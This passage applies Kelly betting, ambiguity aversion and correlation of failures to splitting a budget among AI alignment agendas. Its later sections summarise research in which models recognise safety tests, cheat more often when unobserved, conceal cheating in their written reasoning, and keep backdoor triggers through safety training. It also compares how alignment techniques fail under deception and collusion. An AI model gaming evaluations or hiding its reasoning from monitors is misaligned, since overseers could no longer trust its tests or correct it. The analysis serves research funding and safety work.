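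Risk aversion can have the opposite effect. In the 2003 draft by Klibanoff and colleagues, an investor divides money between two assets. One pays $3 or $1 per dollar with known even odds. The other pays $2 or $1, and the chance of the higher payment is either a quarter or three quarters. As the investor's ambiguity aversion rises from 0 to 200, the share in the asset with known odds rises from 48 to 64 percent. If risk aversion rises instead, that share falls towards a third, because holding the ambiguous asset spreads the risk. C resembles the ambiguous asset in the example. A risk-averse funder wants it for its independence, while an ambiguity-averse one avoids it because experts disagree about it.

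### Investors who learn as they go

These are one-off choices, whereas funders make grants every year and learn something in between. Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, were the first to solve the portfolio formula for an investor who updates beliefs continuously as prices move. In their examples, the ambiguity-averse investor holds less of the risky asset, but risk aversion affects the final result much more. In the notation used here, raising T from 2 to 400 while L stays at 2 reduces the variance of final wealth by about as much as raising L to 4 and T to 10.

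This is partly because of the market they chose. The asset's average growth is either 3 or 9 percent a year and the investor has three months, so not knowing which is right contributes less than 1 percent of the variance of a fixed holding. Disagreement about A contributes about 7 percent of A's variance, so it would matter at a lower T, though that T would still be well above L. Their examples also have only one risky asset, so they can't show whether learning would reduce concentration in familiar assets.

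In *Optimal Investment in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, Bäuerle and Mahayni (2023) studied a related problem and found that an ambiguity-averse investor acts exactly like an ordinary one who started with more pessimistic beliefs. Penalising disagreement is then roughly equivalent to lowering the funder's estimates for the agendas that experts disagree about. A critic could fairly ask why the funder doesn't just state the lower estimates and defend them.

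### Should a funder dislike ambiguity?

In their draft, Klibanoff and colleagues called the case for ambiguity-averse preferences debatable. They claimed only that many people would still find their Ellsberg choices justified after thinking them over.

The usual defence of ambiguity aversion is that the evidence doesn't support a precise credence, so a funder who treats A's 0.30 like the known odds of a lottery is claiming knowledge it doesn't have. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the literature on beliefs that no single probability distribution can express. But this defence suits maxmin better than the smooth model, which requires a precise weight for every candidate probability, because a funder who can't justify 0.30 is unlikely to be able to justify those weights.

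A funder can defend the smooth model by accepting the weights but treating them as less reliable than known probabilities. It might give a particular expert a 20 percent chance of being the best informed, and still want to be more cautious about that guess than about a known 20 percent chance in a lottery. The objection is that A has a 0.30 probability of working either way. At T = 50, the funder gives up 7 million expected units of benefit to reduce its exposure to errors in the estimates, and it isn't obvious that anyone the research is meant to protect would want that trade.

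It is also unclear what the candidate probabilities refer to. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived the smooth model from axioms for a decision maker who believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. Counting the balls would reveal them for Ellsberg's urn. But an agenda works or fails only once, and that result can't show whether its chance of success was 0.2 or 0.4. The funder could treat the estimates as rival theories about how hard alignment is, which evidence might eventually settle, but then experts would have to explain which theory their number comes from.

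The rule is flexible enough to justify almost any split. Hara and Honda (2018), in *Implied Ambiguity*, work backwards from a given portfolio to identify when some ambiguity-averse investor would choose it. In the example, equal shares are optimal at T = 50 if the experts' standard deviations are about 0.12, 0.095 and 0.055 instead of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.10. A funder could easily find figures to support the split it wants, so it should record its estimates of disagreement before calculating anything.

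### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism that ambiguity-averse people may avoid information also applies to the smooth model. Suppose someone with the square-root φ holds a $1 bet on "black or yellow". Before the payout, an assistant offers to tell them whether the ball is yellow and let them switch to "red or yellow".

If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the weight on the urn with many black balls rises from a half to three quarters. Red now scores 0.68 and black 0.61, so the person switches to red. But a plan to bet on red whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", which they rejected at the start. Someone who foresees the switch would pay up to about 4 cents not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

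One reply is that ambiguity-averse decision-makers should choose a plan at the start and stick to it. New information then can't make them worse off by their initial standards, because ignoring it is one of the available plans. A funder could do this by deciding, before it commissions an evaluation of an agenda, how each possible result would change its grants. It would have to follow the plan even if the results made another one look better.

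Another approach is to consider only strategies that the investor will never want to abandon. According to Bäuerle and MacKay, a 2024 study by Zhang did this with the same portfolio formula, but in a way that prevented the investor from learning the unknown growth rates. For maxmin, economists have found sets of probabilities that avoid the inconsistency, provided the order in which evidence arrives is fixed in advance, which it rarely is in research. Siniscalchi's defence of avoiding information is easier to accept when someone is betting on an urn than when a funder is turning down a free evaluation.

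### When familiarity follows funding

Investors are often familiar with a company because they live nearby or work there, whereas funders become familiar with an agenda largely by paying for it. Grants produce papers, people who can review further proposals, and a record of what went wrong, all of which can bring estimates closer together.

An ambiguity-averse rule can reinforce its own allocations. Suppose the funder splits its money 27/73/0 among A, B and C at T = 50, and the research on B halves the standard deviation of B's estimates without changing their average. The next split is 17/83/0. B gains another $10 million although experts on average think it no more likely to work, and C still gets no money for research that might help experts agree about it. The formula doesn't include the value of what funders learn from a grant, though a funder could make an exception for research that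 reduces ambiguity.

The S-process treats disagreement in nearly the opposite way. It can fund C because one evaluator is enthusiastic even though the others aren't, whereas an ambiguity-averse funder would count that disagreement against C.

Agreement is also a poor measure of knowledge. Experts may give similar estimates for B because they trained in the same few groups or read the same papers. An agenda that only one person has assessed shows no disagreement, so the formula would give it no penalty, as if it were perfectly understood. The evidence on investors who favour familiar companies is mixed. Boyle and colleagues cite two studies that found some evidence that concentrated portfolios did better than diversified ones, and two that found none.

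A funder with these doubts could set a minimum for the standard deviation it enters for each agenda. With a minimum of 0.10, the split at T = 50 would change from 27/73/0 to about 41/39/19.

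## Kelly-type rules: bet in proportion to belief

Most of the rules so far treat the $100 million as a budget to divide once. The Kelly rule comes from a different problem, in which a gambler bets repeatedly with whatever money is left. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined someone who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched, the bets pay even money, and noise on the wire makes some of the results wrong.

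Suppose the wire is right 60 percent of the time. A gambler who bets everything on each game multiplies their expected money by 1.2 each time. After ten games, their expected money is about six times what they started with, but they have only a 0.6 percent chance of having any left.

If they bet a fraction f of their money instead, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. They win about 60 percent of games in the long run, so the average growth per game approaches

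0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

This is also the expected logarithm of the gambler's money after one game, if they start with one dollar. It is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. A gambler who bets 20 percent of their money each time can expect growth of about 2 percent per game. One who bets 40 percent will slowly lose money, even though every bet is in their favour.

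Kelly showed that if the game never ends, a gambler who maximises expected log wealth is certain to get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and to stay ahead. He used the logarithm because wins and losses multiply a gambler's money, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so results average out over many games. He did not assume that people value money logarithmically.

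### A race with one winner

At a racetrack, the gambler divides all their money among several horses, and only one wins. Let q be the gambler's credence that a particular horse will win, x the share of money on it, and r the amount each dollar returns if it does. Expected log wealth is the sum of q log(rx) over all the horses, which equals the sum of q log r plus the sum of q log x. The gambler can only affect the second sum. At the best split, moving a little money between horses gains nothing, so q/x is the same for every horse:

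q/x = m, so x = q/m.

The shares and the credences both add up to one, so m = 1 and x = q.

The gambler should therefore bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) derives the same result from information theory, where the growth a gambler loses by betting in other proportions is a standard measure of how far those proportions are from the true probabilities.

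If a funder is sure that exactly one of the three agendas is right, and its credences are in the ratio 3:2:1, it should give $50 million to A, $33 million to B and $17 million to C. The marginal-value rule gave the same split when returns to research were logarithmic, but here the logarithm applies to the funder's own resources.

The two rules give different answers when some successes are worth more than others. Suppose C would be worth six times as much as A or B if it worked. With logarithmic returns, the marginal-value rule would raise C's share to 55 percent. The Kelly split would still be 50/33/17, because the size of the prize appears only in the sum the funder can't affect. Kelly wrote that the gambler "ignores the posted odds", and the lecture notes *CS 8803 Sequence Prediction* conclude that even fantastic odds don't justify betting a larger share on a long shot than its chance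 of winning. This is odd advice for a funder, who presumably cares how much good each agenda would do.

A more attractive feature is that, unlike the minimax-regret split, this one doesn't depend on how finely a survey divides the field. If someone lists C as two agendas with half the credence each, the two still get 17 percent between them.

However, several of the agendas in the example could work, or none could, and the chance that exactly one works is only about 24 percent. If the funder learned that exactly one would work, its credences would become 55, 18 and 27 percent, because B seldom works without A.

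### When everything can fail

If the funder spends its whole budget, there is a 59 percent chance that all three agendas fail and leave it with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the funder's expected log wealth is minus infinity however it divides the money. The rule can't rank the splits unless the funder keeps some money back.

Kelly solved a version of this problem for a racetrack that takes a cut of the bets. Suppose again that every saved dollar is certain to yield 0.12 units of benefit later, and that at most one agenda can work, with chances of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. That leaves a 0.40 chance that none does. Under Kelly's method, the funder should save $62.5 million and give $22.5 million to A, $12.5 million to B and $2.5 million to C.

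C gets money even though a dollar given to it has an expected yield of only 0.10 units, less than that of a saved dollar. It is worth funding because it pays off only when A and B have failed. Kelly noticed that his gambler would sometimes take bets with a negative expected gain, and *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?* (Whelan, 2023) found in simulations that such bets would be common.

With the correlations in the original example, the funder would save about $79 million and give $20 million to A, almost nothing to B and nothing to C. B tends to work when A does, so it offers little protection if A fails. C is independent of the other two, so it is no more likely to pay off when they fail.

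Under this rule, the share a funder saves is at least the probability that every agenda fails, however little a saved dollar is worth. In the example, the funder saves at least $59 million for a future in which no agenda has worked, when the money may come too late to help.

When each bet can change the total by only a small fraction r, log(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2, so maximising expected log wealth gives nearly the same split as the mean-variance rule with L = 1. For the 60 percent bet, the mean-variance rule gives 21 percent and the Kelly rule gives 20. The approximation fails for all-or-nothing agendas. At L = 1, the mean-variance split was 90/10/0 with no money saved, which is infinitely bad under the Kelly rule.

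### Logarithmic utility in disguise?

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for years, including in a 1979 paper, that Kelly's rule suits only people whose utility is logarithmic in money, meaning that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. Whelan agrees and adds that most people probably don't have this utility function. Stiffelman says Samuelson was wrong to call the logarithm arbitrary, and cites proofs by the information theorist Thomas Cover that the rule maximises long-run wealth and performs well against rival strategies over short periods.

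The same dispute arose on the forum LessWrong. In "Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility", SimonM argued that the rule is really about repeated bets that compound. He wrote that people may not know their utility function but do know they want to act in ways they can repeat without risking ruin. Abram Demski replied in "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility" that nearly all the good arguments for the rule assume logarithmic utility somewhere.

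Repetition by itself doesn't change what a person should maximise. If bets are independent, someone who wants to maximise expected money should do so on every bet, however many there are. This strategy almost always ends in ruin, but the few cases where the gambler keeps winning bring in enough to make up for that.

Another defence is that the Kelly rule gives the best typical result. Demski considers 100 flips of a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and takes it on tails. Someone who starts with $100 and bets half their money each time ends with $100 if they get 50 heads, the typical result. They end with $400 after 51 heads and $25 after 49, which average well over $100. The Kelly rule, which bets a quarter of their money each time, does better in the typical case by giving up much of the gain in the lucky ones.

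Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, tried to avoid utility functions. Peters argued that averaging over possible outcomes makes sense for an insurer with many policies at once, but a person who faces gambles one after another should average over time. Wealth can grow without limit, so it has no useful average over time, but its growth rate does. Demski objects that choosing the growth rate, which compares amounts by their ratio, is another way of taking a logarithm.

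He accepts one argument that doesn't depend on utility, which is that no other strategy has more than an even chance of finishing ahead of a Kelly bettor. This matters to someone who wants to be richer than their rivals, but an alignment funder has little reason to care whether it outperforms other funders.

Samuelson and Demski seem to have the better case. Cover's theorems are true, but they show what happens to a Kelly bettor, and a funder still has to decide whether it wants that result. Kelly conceded that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke compared with having a fortune.

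Altruists disagree about how to value money. One argument is that a donor's long-run influence depends on its share of the world's wealth. If influence is proportional to that share, a donor who wants as much influence as possible should invest roughly as if its utility were logarithmic. But a donor would presumably spend its first percentage point of world wealth on the best opportunities and the next on worse ones. It should then be more cautious than a Kelly bettor, as most individuals are.

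In *Asset Allocation and Leverage for Altruists with Constraints*, Dickens models altruists as having logarithmic utility and concludes that a small investor should try to maximise the growth of all altruists' money combined. Open Philanthropy's figure of 0.375 for how quickly returns diminish at GiveWell's charities suggests taking more risk than that. All these arguments concern how to invest an endowment before giving it away. An endowment can compound, so the Kelly rule may suit a foundation's investments better than its grants.

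### A defence for a single bet

Scott Garrabrant's *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* defends the Kelly rule without relying on repeated bets. In its example, someone with $100 thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Garrabrant treats the version of this person who will see heads as the owner of $60, and the version who will see tails as the owner of $40. Each bets everything on their own outcome at even odds. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

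The same reasoning applies to groups. If a second person has $100 and thinks tails has a 90 percent chance, they bet $80 on tails, so the two people together bet a net $60 on tails. A third person with $200 who trusts them equally would give tails a 65 percent chance and also bet $60 on it. A funder could therefore divide its budget equally between two experts, let each bet according to their own credences, and get the same result as if it had averaged their views. If everyone instead bet all their money on the more likely outcome, the first two people's bets would cancel out and the third person would bet $200 on tails.

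This consistency would help a funder with several panels or programme officers. But the argument depends on treating possible future selves as people with a claim to a fair share, and Garrabrant acknowledges that betting all $100 on heads yields more in expectation. As with the penalty for ambiguity, it is hard to see why the people the research is meant to protect should accept a lower expected benefit, here so that each hypothesis about alignment gets its share of the money.

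### Grants don't refill the bankroll

Kelly described a case where his rule doesn't apply. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payoff. In the long run, he will have more money than anyone who bets the dollar differently.

A grantmaker is much more like this gambler than the one with the private wire. When an alignment agenda succeeds, the public benefits, and the funder's budget for next year still depends mainly on its donors. By Kelly's reasoning, a funder with a fixed annual budget and constant returns should give everything to A.

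Alex Mennen, in *Why bet Kelly?*, bases the same distinction on what limits the size of a bet. Gamblers limited by their own wealth should act as if their utility were logarithmic, while those limited by how much others will accept should maximise expected value. A commenter under SimonM's post cites high-frequency traders, who couldn't bet twice as much if they had twice the money. Funders who lack promising applications are in a similar position.

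Kelly's long-run results also require each bet to have a new outcome. A funder that backs A every year for a decade is largely making one bet in instalments, because if an assumption behind A is false this year, it will still be false next year.

Even for a gambler who reinvests, the advantage of Kelly betting may take a long time to show. In the 60 percent game, someone who bets 40 percent each time has a 38 percent chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor after ten bets, and about a 13 percent chance after 100. If funders decide once a year, ten bets take a decade, and they may not have that many rounds left. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant agrees that the long-run argument is hard to use when only a few rounds remain, but he still thinks the fairness argument supports Kelly betting even for a single bet.

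The best reply is that an agenda with impressive early results may attract new donors, and good researchers may join a field that seems to be making progress. If so, successful grants add to the resources available for later ones, even though the original funder never gets its money back. A large and visible failure might also drive people away, which would be a reason to avoid putting all the money into A.

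How strongly this supports proportional shares depends on the funder's other income. Suppose exactly one agenda will work and every dollar spent on it attracts two dollars next year. If the funder has no other income, it maximises its expected log resources by splitting its budget 50/33/17. If it will also receive $100 million next year whatever happens, the best split is 70/30/0. With a guaranteed $400 million, the best split is 100/0/0, because even a complete failure would leave the funder with plenty to spend.

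Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown rapidly since 2024, presumably more because of donors' wealth and concern about AI than because of returns on earlier grants. Compounding may matter more for a small new field that would lose its only donors if its first projects failed.

### Betting less than Kelly recommends

Gamblers who use the rule often bet only a fixed fraction of the recommended amount, a practice called fractional Kelly. In the 60 percent game, a half-Kelly bettor stakes 10 percent instead of 20 and still gets about three-quarters of the maximum growth rate.

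The main reason to bet less than the full Kelly amount is that people overestimate their chances. If the true probability is 55 percent, someone who believes it is 60 percent and bets 20 percent of their money will see roughly no growth. A half-Kelly bettor with the same belief stakes 10 percent, which is the best bet at 55 percent. Mennen's reasons for betting less include biased estimates and the possibility that there won't be many more bets.

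Garrabrant interprets half Kelly as a compromise between the gambler's opinion and the market's. At even odds the market's probability is 50 percent, so a gambler who believes 60 percent bets as if the probability were 55 percent, the average of the two. A Bayesian would trust their own judgement more after a run of wins, but a half-Kelly bettor keeps giving the market the same weight. Garrabrant thinks this is reasonable for people who don't fully trust themselves to update their beliefs correctly.

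Fractional Kelly is less reliable as an adjustment for general risk aversion. A common rule of thumb is that someone twice as risk-averse as a person with logarithmic utility should bet half as much. By Whelan's formula, this is about right for the 60 percent game. But for a bet with a 30 percent chance of winning at odds that imply 10 percent, such a person should stake only about 40 percent of the Kelly amount. Whelan also found that bettors who wrongly believe they know better than the bookmaker lose more by optimising across all the horses together than by sizing each bet separately, because they bet more in total.

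A funder has no market price to average its credences with, so it has to choose a reference point. If it divides half its budget in proportion to its credences and half equally, the split changes from 50/33/17 to 42/33/25. Moving its best guesses halfway to their average and betting in proportion to the results gives the same shares. The funder could instead use the field's current spending as its reference point, but then an agenda that everyone else neglects would get less from this funder too.

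## How agendas succeed and fail together

The correlation between A and B changed the split under the mean-variance and Kelly rules, while a funder who maximised expected benefit could ignore it. But the example assumes that a success in A is worth the same whether or not B works. If that assumption is wrong, correlation matters even to a funder who doesn't mind risk.

Alignment agendas could combine in any of three ways, which vaccines illustrate. The benefits of vaccines against three different diseases add up. If three candidate vaccines target the same disease, one success may be enough, and a second adds little. A vaccine, its vials and the refrigerated lorries that deliver it are all needed, so if any one fails, the others are useless.

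### When one success is enough

Suppose each agenda costs $50 million and achieves nothing with less, so the funder can back only two. If benefits add up, the funder should look at the expected number of successes. The last two columns cover the cases where one success is enough and where both are needed.

| Pair | Expected successes | At least one works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, if independent | 0.50 | 44.0% | 6.0% |
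| A and B, with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.50 | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| A and C | 0.40 | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| B and C | 0.30 | 28.0% | 2.0% |

The chance that at least one of two agendas works is the sum of their individual chances minus the chance that both work. If A and B were independent, this would be 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.44. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both work rises to about 0.152, so the chance that at least one works falls to about 0.348. For A and C, which are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.37. The funder should therefore choose A and C, although C is half as likely to work as B.

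Once the funder has chosen A, a second agenda helps only if it works when A fails. The chance that A fails and B works is 4.8 percent, compared with 7 percent for C. C would still be the better second choice if its overall chance of working were only 7 percent.

When the result is either a solution or nothing, any funder who wants a solution will pick the pair of agendas most likely to produce one, whether or not the funder is risk-averse.

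The ranking could easily reverse, though. A and B are the better pair if the correlation is below about 0.38. They are also better if a second success is worth more than about 18 percent of the first, because A and B are five times as likely as A and C to both succeed. A second working alignment method could well be worth that much, for instance if each method catches problems the other misses.

Venture capital firms have a similar problem, since they often need a minimum number of very large successes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) describes a portfolio of 40 start-ups, each with a 4 percent chance of becoming a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion. Correlation between the companies doesn't change the expected number of unicorns, which is 1.6, but it makes the companies more likely to succeed or fail together. Investing equally in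 five sectors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because companies in different sectors may still share a region or a type of founder.

### When every agenda is needed

Correlation helps if A, B and C all have to work. The chance that all three work is 0.6 percent if they are independent and 1.5 percent if A and B have a correlation of 0.5. C's independence is no longer an advantage, because C working is worth nothing if the others fail.

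The three agendas cost $50 million each, so a funder with $100 million can't pay for them all, and its money achieves nothing unless someone else covers the third. But suppose that a smaller grant buys a proportionally smaller chance of success, and that the agendas succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three work is then the product of the three best guesses multiplied by the product of the three grants (measured in units of $50 million). The split affects only the product of the grants, which is largest when the grants are equal, so equal shares are best however much the agendas' chances differ.

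Alignment is probably a mixture of these cases. A and B might be alternative ways to train a safe system, while C is the only way to check that a system is safe. A solution then requires C and at least one of the others. Funding A and B, the agendas most likely to work, gives no chance of a solution, whereas funding A and C gives a 3 percent chance.

### Shared assumptions

A correlation of 0.5 is hard to estimate directly, but a funder can calculate it from an assumption that two agendas share. Suppose A and B can work only if the assumption is true, are otherwise independent, and still have overall chances of 0.30 and 0.20. The correlation is 0.49 if the assumption has a 40 percent chance of being true, but only 0.08 if it has an 80 percent chance. So a shared assumption makes agendas fail together only if it is fairly doubtful. In this model, C is the better partner for A when the assumption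 has less than about a 46 percent chance of being true.

Krakovna listed several assumptions on which safety researchers differed in 2017, besides whether future AI systems will resemble present ones. One was how abstractly to approach a problem. To teach a system human values, for example, researchers could write down explicit ethical constraints or design a procedure for working out what people would want. Another was whether to define a concept directly or have the system learn it from data. One group had tried to define an AI system's impact on the world using about 20 billion variables, while another had taught a system to do a backflip from human feedback, because a backflip is hard to specify. Researchers also differed on whether advanced AI will be a single unified system or many separately trained parts that can check each other.

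Krakovna thought researchers were neglecting modular systems and less popular learning algorithms. Funding work on neglected assumptions makes most sense where one success is enough. Krakovna also suggested combining approaches within a single problem. For example, a system might have both an explicit rule to keep the air breathable and a general concept of harm that includes air pollution, so that one would still protect people if the other failed.

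The list helps a funder start finding correlations, but the funder also has to estimate a probability for each item, and those probabilities change. In 2017 it was unclear whether advanced AI would resemble the neural networks of the time. Most alignment agendas now assume that it will, and this looks much safer to assume than it did then, so the assumption presumably creates less correlation between agendas today.

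### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They started from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can work when another fails. Nuclear power plants rely on it, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have adopted it as part of their approach to AI safety.

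If any one of ten techniques is enough for safety, and each fails 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent and 10 percent when they always fail together. Even without perfect correlation, a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats all ten would make the risk about a hundred million times higher than under independence.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and RLAIF uses ratings from another AI system that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable system on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined results to train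 a stronger one. The other three were debate, representation engineering and Scientist AI. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They considered these failure modes, or conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

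- **Cost:** developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
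- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means a technique is vulnerable, a dash means it isn't, and a question mark means it's unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
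|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | – | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | yes | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

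RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only because it has no AI evaluator for the model to collude with. All three are cheap because they fit into the way companies already train models, which is also why they share so many weaknesses. A developer who used all three would have little more protection than one who used RLHF alone. An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Dung and Mai cite, supports this. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

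Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In theory, honest strategies can win debates, so debate could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering might not, since a model that became deceptive before researchers applied the technique might learn to fool it. But representation engineering doesn't require anyone to judge the model's work, and it might suppress the internal features behind emergent misalignment. The only weakness in both rows is generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI.

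Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering and with ordinary training methods. They also suggest that public projects pursue Scientist AI, since competing companies probably won't accept its drawbacks. More generally, they think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The same reasoning favours C over B as a partner for A.

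Dung and Mai filled in the table using their own judgement, informed by the literature, and call the analysis highly exploratory. Their text differs from the table in places. There, they describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four, and they count capability as a definite weakness of Scientist AI. They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and other methods that limit the harm from a misaligned system, although these might fail under quite different conditions.

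The table contains no probabilities, which is a bigger problem for a funder. Two techniques that share five unlikely failure modes could be less correlated than two that share one likely failure mode. To calculate a correlation from the table, a funder would need experts to estimate how likely each condition is and how often each technique would still work under it.

The case for combining techniques also assumes that developers can use them together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are largely compatible, but debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Even a technique that developers can't combine with the others may be worth keeping in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, it would help to have a tested way to train models that don't.

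### Weak points across the field

Several agendas use one AI system to supervise another, which works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after correcting for accuracy. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

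Debate, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation could therefore miss the same problems even if the models involved don't collude. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate how independent a group of models is. A funder who counts organisations or agendas could similarly overestimate how independent their grants are.

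Dependence on behavioural tests is a weakness that even more agendas share. Researchers use these tests to decide whether a technique has made a model safer, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which records came from tests. Each model's score is roughly the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

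*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Funding research on models from different countries therefore won't avoid the problem of test awareness.

Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models notice a test without being asked and act on it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found a large change in behaviour in one Anthropic model. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative.

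In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. For a funder, this is hardly more reassuring than models that cheat only when nobody is testing them, because it means test results can be wrong in either direction.

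Researchers could instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning may not reflect what the model does. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises experiments in which Chen and colleagues gave models hints. The models mentioned using the hints in well under 20 percent of cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

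Training can make a model less likely to mention its cheating in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The run with direct pressure wasn't part of any production model.

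The UK AI Security Institute has seen similar changes in its own tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Interpretability may be less vulnerable to models recognizing that they are being tested, because it examines their internal activity directly. It might also make the tests that other agendas depend on more reliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found internal signals of test awareness that researchers could manipulate. If researchers can reliably switch such signals off, they can test a model while it behaves as it would in real use. Interpretability would then help other agendas succeed, and a funder who treated it only as an alternative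 to them would undervalue it.

A weakness shared by the whole field favours different agendas from one shared by only A and B. Suppose that all three agendas need trustworthy behavioural tests to work, that the chance of having such tests is 40 percent, and that the agendas are otherwise independent. If one success is enough, A and B now have a 35 percent chance of producing it, compared with 32.5 percent for A and C. B is again the better partner for A, because untrustworthy tests would now make C fail too.

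In that situation, the funder might do better to work on the weakness, for example by paying for tests that models can't recognise. If this raised the chance that researchers can trust the tests from 40 to 50 percent, the chance that A or B works would rise from 35 to about 44 percent. If the funder instead added C without improving the tests, the chance that at least one of the three works would be only about 36 percent.

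## How much anyone knows about the payoffs, and how fast it changes

All of these rules require estimates of how promising each agenda is. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) made what they describe as the first attempt to rank a comprehensive list of technical research areas in AI reliability and security by expert judgement. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew.

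Raters scored their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement. The table shows the top four and some agendas an alignment funder might compare, with the number of raters in brackets.

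| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
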